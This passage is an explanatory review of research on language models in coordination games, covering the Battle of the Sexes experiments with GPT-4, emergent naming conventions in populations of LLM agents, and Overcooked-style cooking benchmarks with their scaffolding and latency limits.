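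The researchers called the two options F and J, gave each model the full history of the game in every prompt, and asked for a one-word answer. They tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models with each other and with simple programs. GPT-4 did well with a partner that always made the same choice. With a partner that alternated, it kept choosing its preferred option and matched its partner only half the time. It did the same when the researchers changed the wording, the order of the options and the background story.

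The alternating partner never gave in, so GPT-4's stubbornness gained it nothing. It matched five times for 50 points, when following the partner would have earned it 85. (These totals are illustrative calculations from the payoffs.)

GPT-4 could recognize the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round five onward, and when it observed the same game between two other players, it was right from round three. When they asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began alternating in round five. If it chose football until then, it would earn 71 points, most of the way from 50 to 85. GPT-4 had therefore failed to act on a convention it could already identify.

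Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds with GPT-4, using either the ordinary version or the one that predicted first. People who played with the predicting version matched more often, and their scores were about 0.74 standard deviations higher. They were also more likely to believe that their partner was human. All participants had been told that their partner might be a person or a machine, so some may have made allowances that they would not have made for a person.

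Somewhat newer models varied widely in how well they coordinated. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose opposite options in the first round of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated better from the start. By the end, Claude coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama still mostly failed to coordinate.

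### How a group of models settles on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied conventions in larger groups. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters as a "name". Both gain points if they match and lose points if they don't. The model predicts the agent's next choice from a prompt containing the agent's last five interactions, including both players' choices and the agent's score, and the program uses this prediction as the agent's move. The program shuffles the list of letters every time and doesn't tell the agent that it belongs to a group.

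Each group of 24 agents eventually agreed on one name. Groups built on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 rounds of play across the population, and those built on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Changing partners probably helped agents match. With two names to choose from, an agent that matched in its first interaction used the same name again 99% of the time, and an agent that mismatched switched 97% of the time. If the same two agents met again after a mismatch, they would nearly always both switch, as two agents copying each other would. An illustrative calculation gives them only about a 5% chance of matching. With random partners, an agent that has just switched often meets one that hasn't.

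The groups chose some names more often than others, even when individual agents had no clear preference in their first interaction. With the names M and Q, for example, agents chose M 85% of the time after one history of mismatches. When the researchers swapped M and Q throughout that history, agents chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this build up as agents respond to one another. The favored names also differed between models, so two groups built on different models could settle on conflicting conventions.

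Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a name and added committed agents, which are fixed partners that always used the other name. A large enough minority of them changed the whole group's convention, while a smaller minority left the group in a mixed state. Overturning a name that the model favored took more committed agents than overturning one it didn't. In comparable experiments with people, a minority of about 25% was enough.

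The agents' short memory helps explain how a committed minority can get others to adopt its name. For illustration, if a quarter of the population is committed and partners are random, an agent has about a 10% chance that at least three of its last five partners were committed. If it then switches to the new name, it also starts spreading it.

### Language models in the kitchen

Overcooked needs more software around the model, both to describe the kitchen and to turn the model's answer into steps. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) gives the prompt for a cook in the Burrito game. The prompt explains the recipes, the stations and the bonus for filling orders in sequence. It also states that the teammate cannot communicate, and tells the model to infer the teammate's intentions from their position, what they are holding and which stations are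 nearby.

*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and Qin, 2026) tested five models that can read images on 20 maps inspired by Overcooked. The model sees the kitchen from above and chooses a task and a labeled square, and the game moves the cook there. The strongest model completed 35% of the orders. It did better than a scripted program that knew the exact location of every station, so the maps were evidently difficult.

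One model controlled both cooks in this test, though it decided separately for each, so the 35% is closer to a self-play score than to a cross-play score. The model could have missed an order because it misread the image, planned badly or gave the two cooks conflicting jobs, but not because two developers' models had different conventions. Hayler and colleagues recommend Overcooked for future tests of zero-shot coordination.

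Their nearest equivalent to two cooks meeting in Coordination Ring is a tunnel that narrows in the middle. Two agents must swap ends, and every turn loses them a point. Claude Opus 4.5's programs needed five turns when playing their own copies but averaged −68 when paired with one another, so some pairs must have been stuck for a long time. Text agents, which choose again after every move, almost always got through. Grok 4.1 Fast took about six turns with its own copy and GPT-5.2 about nine. This suggests that language models can recover from a head-on meeting if they choose their moves one at a time, but the researchers did not test text agents from different companies together.

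Cooks could avoid some mismatches by talking. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of the game that encourages agents to communicate in ordinary language and measures how they collaborate as well as whether they finish. Good results in such a game would not show that the models started with matching conventions, since they could use messages to agree on who does what. Messages do not always help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 agents playing the Battle of the Sexes in English or Arabic often did slightly better without them.

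Language models are difficult to compare with trained agents because the software around the model contributes to its performance. *LLM-Coordination* (2023), an early evaluation of language models in coordination games, used techniques such as having the model check its own answers. According to Hayler and colleagues, language-model agents in Overcooked and similar games have often needed specialized software to compete with trained agents. A strong result then reflects both the model and its software, and an independently developed partner is unlikely to use the same software.

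This software may supply the convention. If a route-finding program moves the cook, it may determine whether the cook walks clockwise or counterclockwise around the ring, regardless of which model chooses the tasks. Two different models could appear to share a convention because they use the same route-finder.

Hayler and colleagues report that the strongest language-model agents average about 15 points in cross-play in Hanabi, compared with more than 20 for experienced people and more than 24 for the best trained agents. The language models had help from a program that made deductions for them, and they kept their points in games where they lost all their lives, whereas other studies score those games as zero.

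Speed is also a problem when the game runs in real time. Overcooked can run at ten timesteps a second, so a model that took two seconds to answer, for example, would miss 20 timesteps, which is how long a soup takes to cook. By then, its partner might have filled the pot or blocked the route. A simulation can wait for each answer, but it is harder to pause the game for a person playing at normal speed.

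Some designs therefore combine a slow language model with a fast controller. *Large Language Models and Video Games* (2024) describes an early example for Overcooked, whose developers reported that it responded faster and cooperated better than the agents they compared it with. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), the planner runs in the background while the controller acts, and it sends a short instruction only when the controller is ready for a new one or the plan needs to change. The controller can step around a partner without waiting for the planner, but a change of convention, such as starting to pass onions over the counter, may have to wait for the next instruction.
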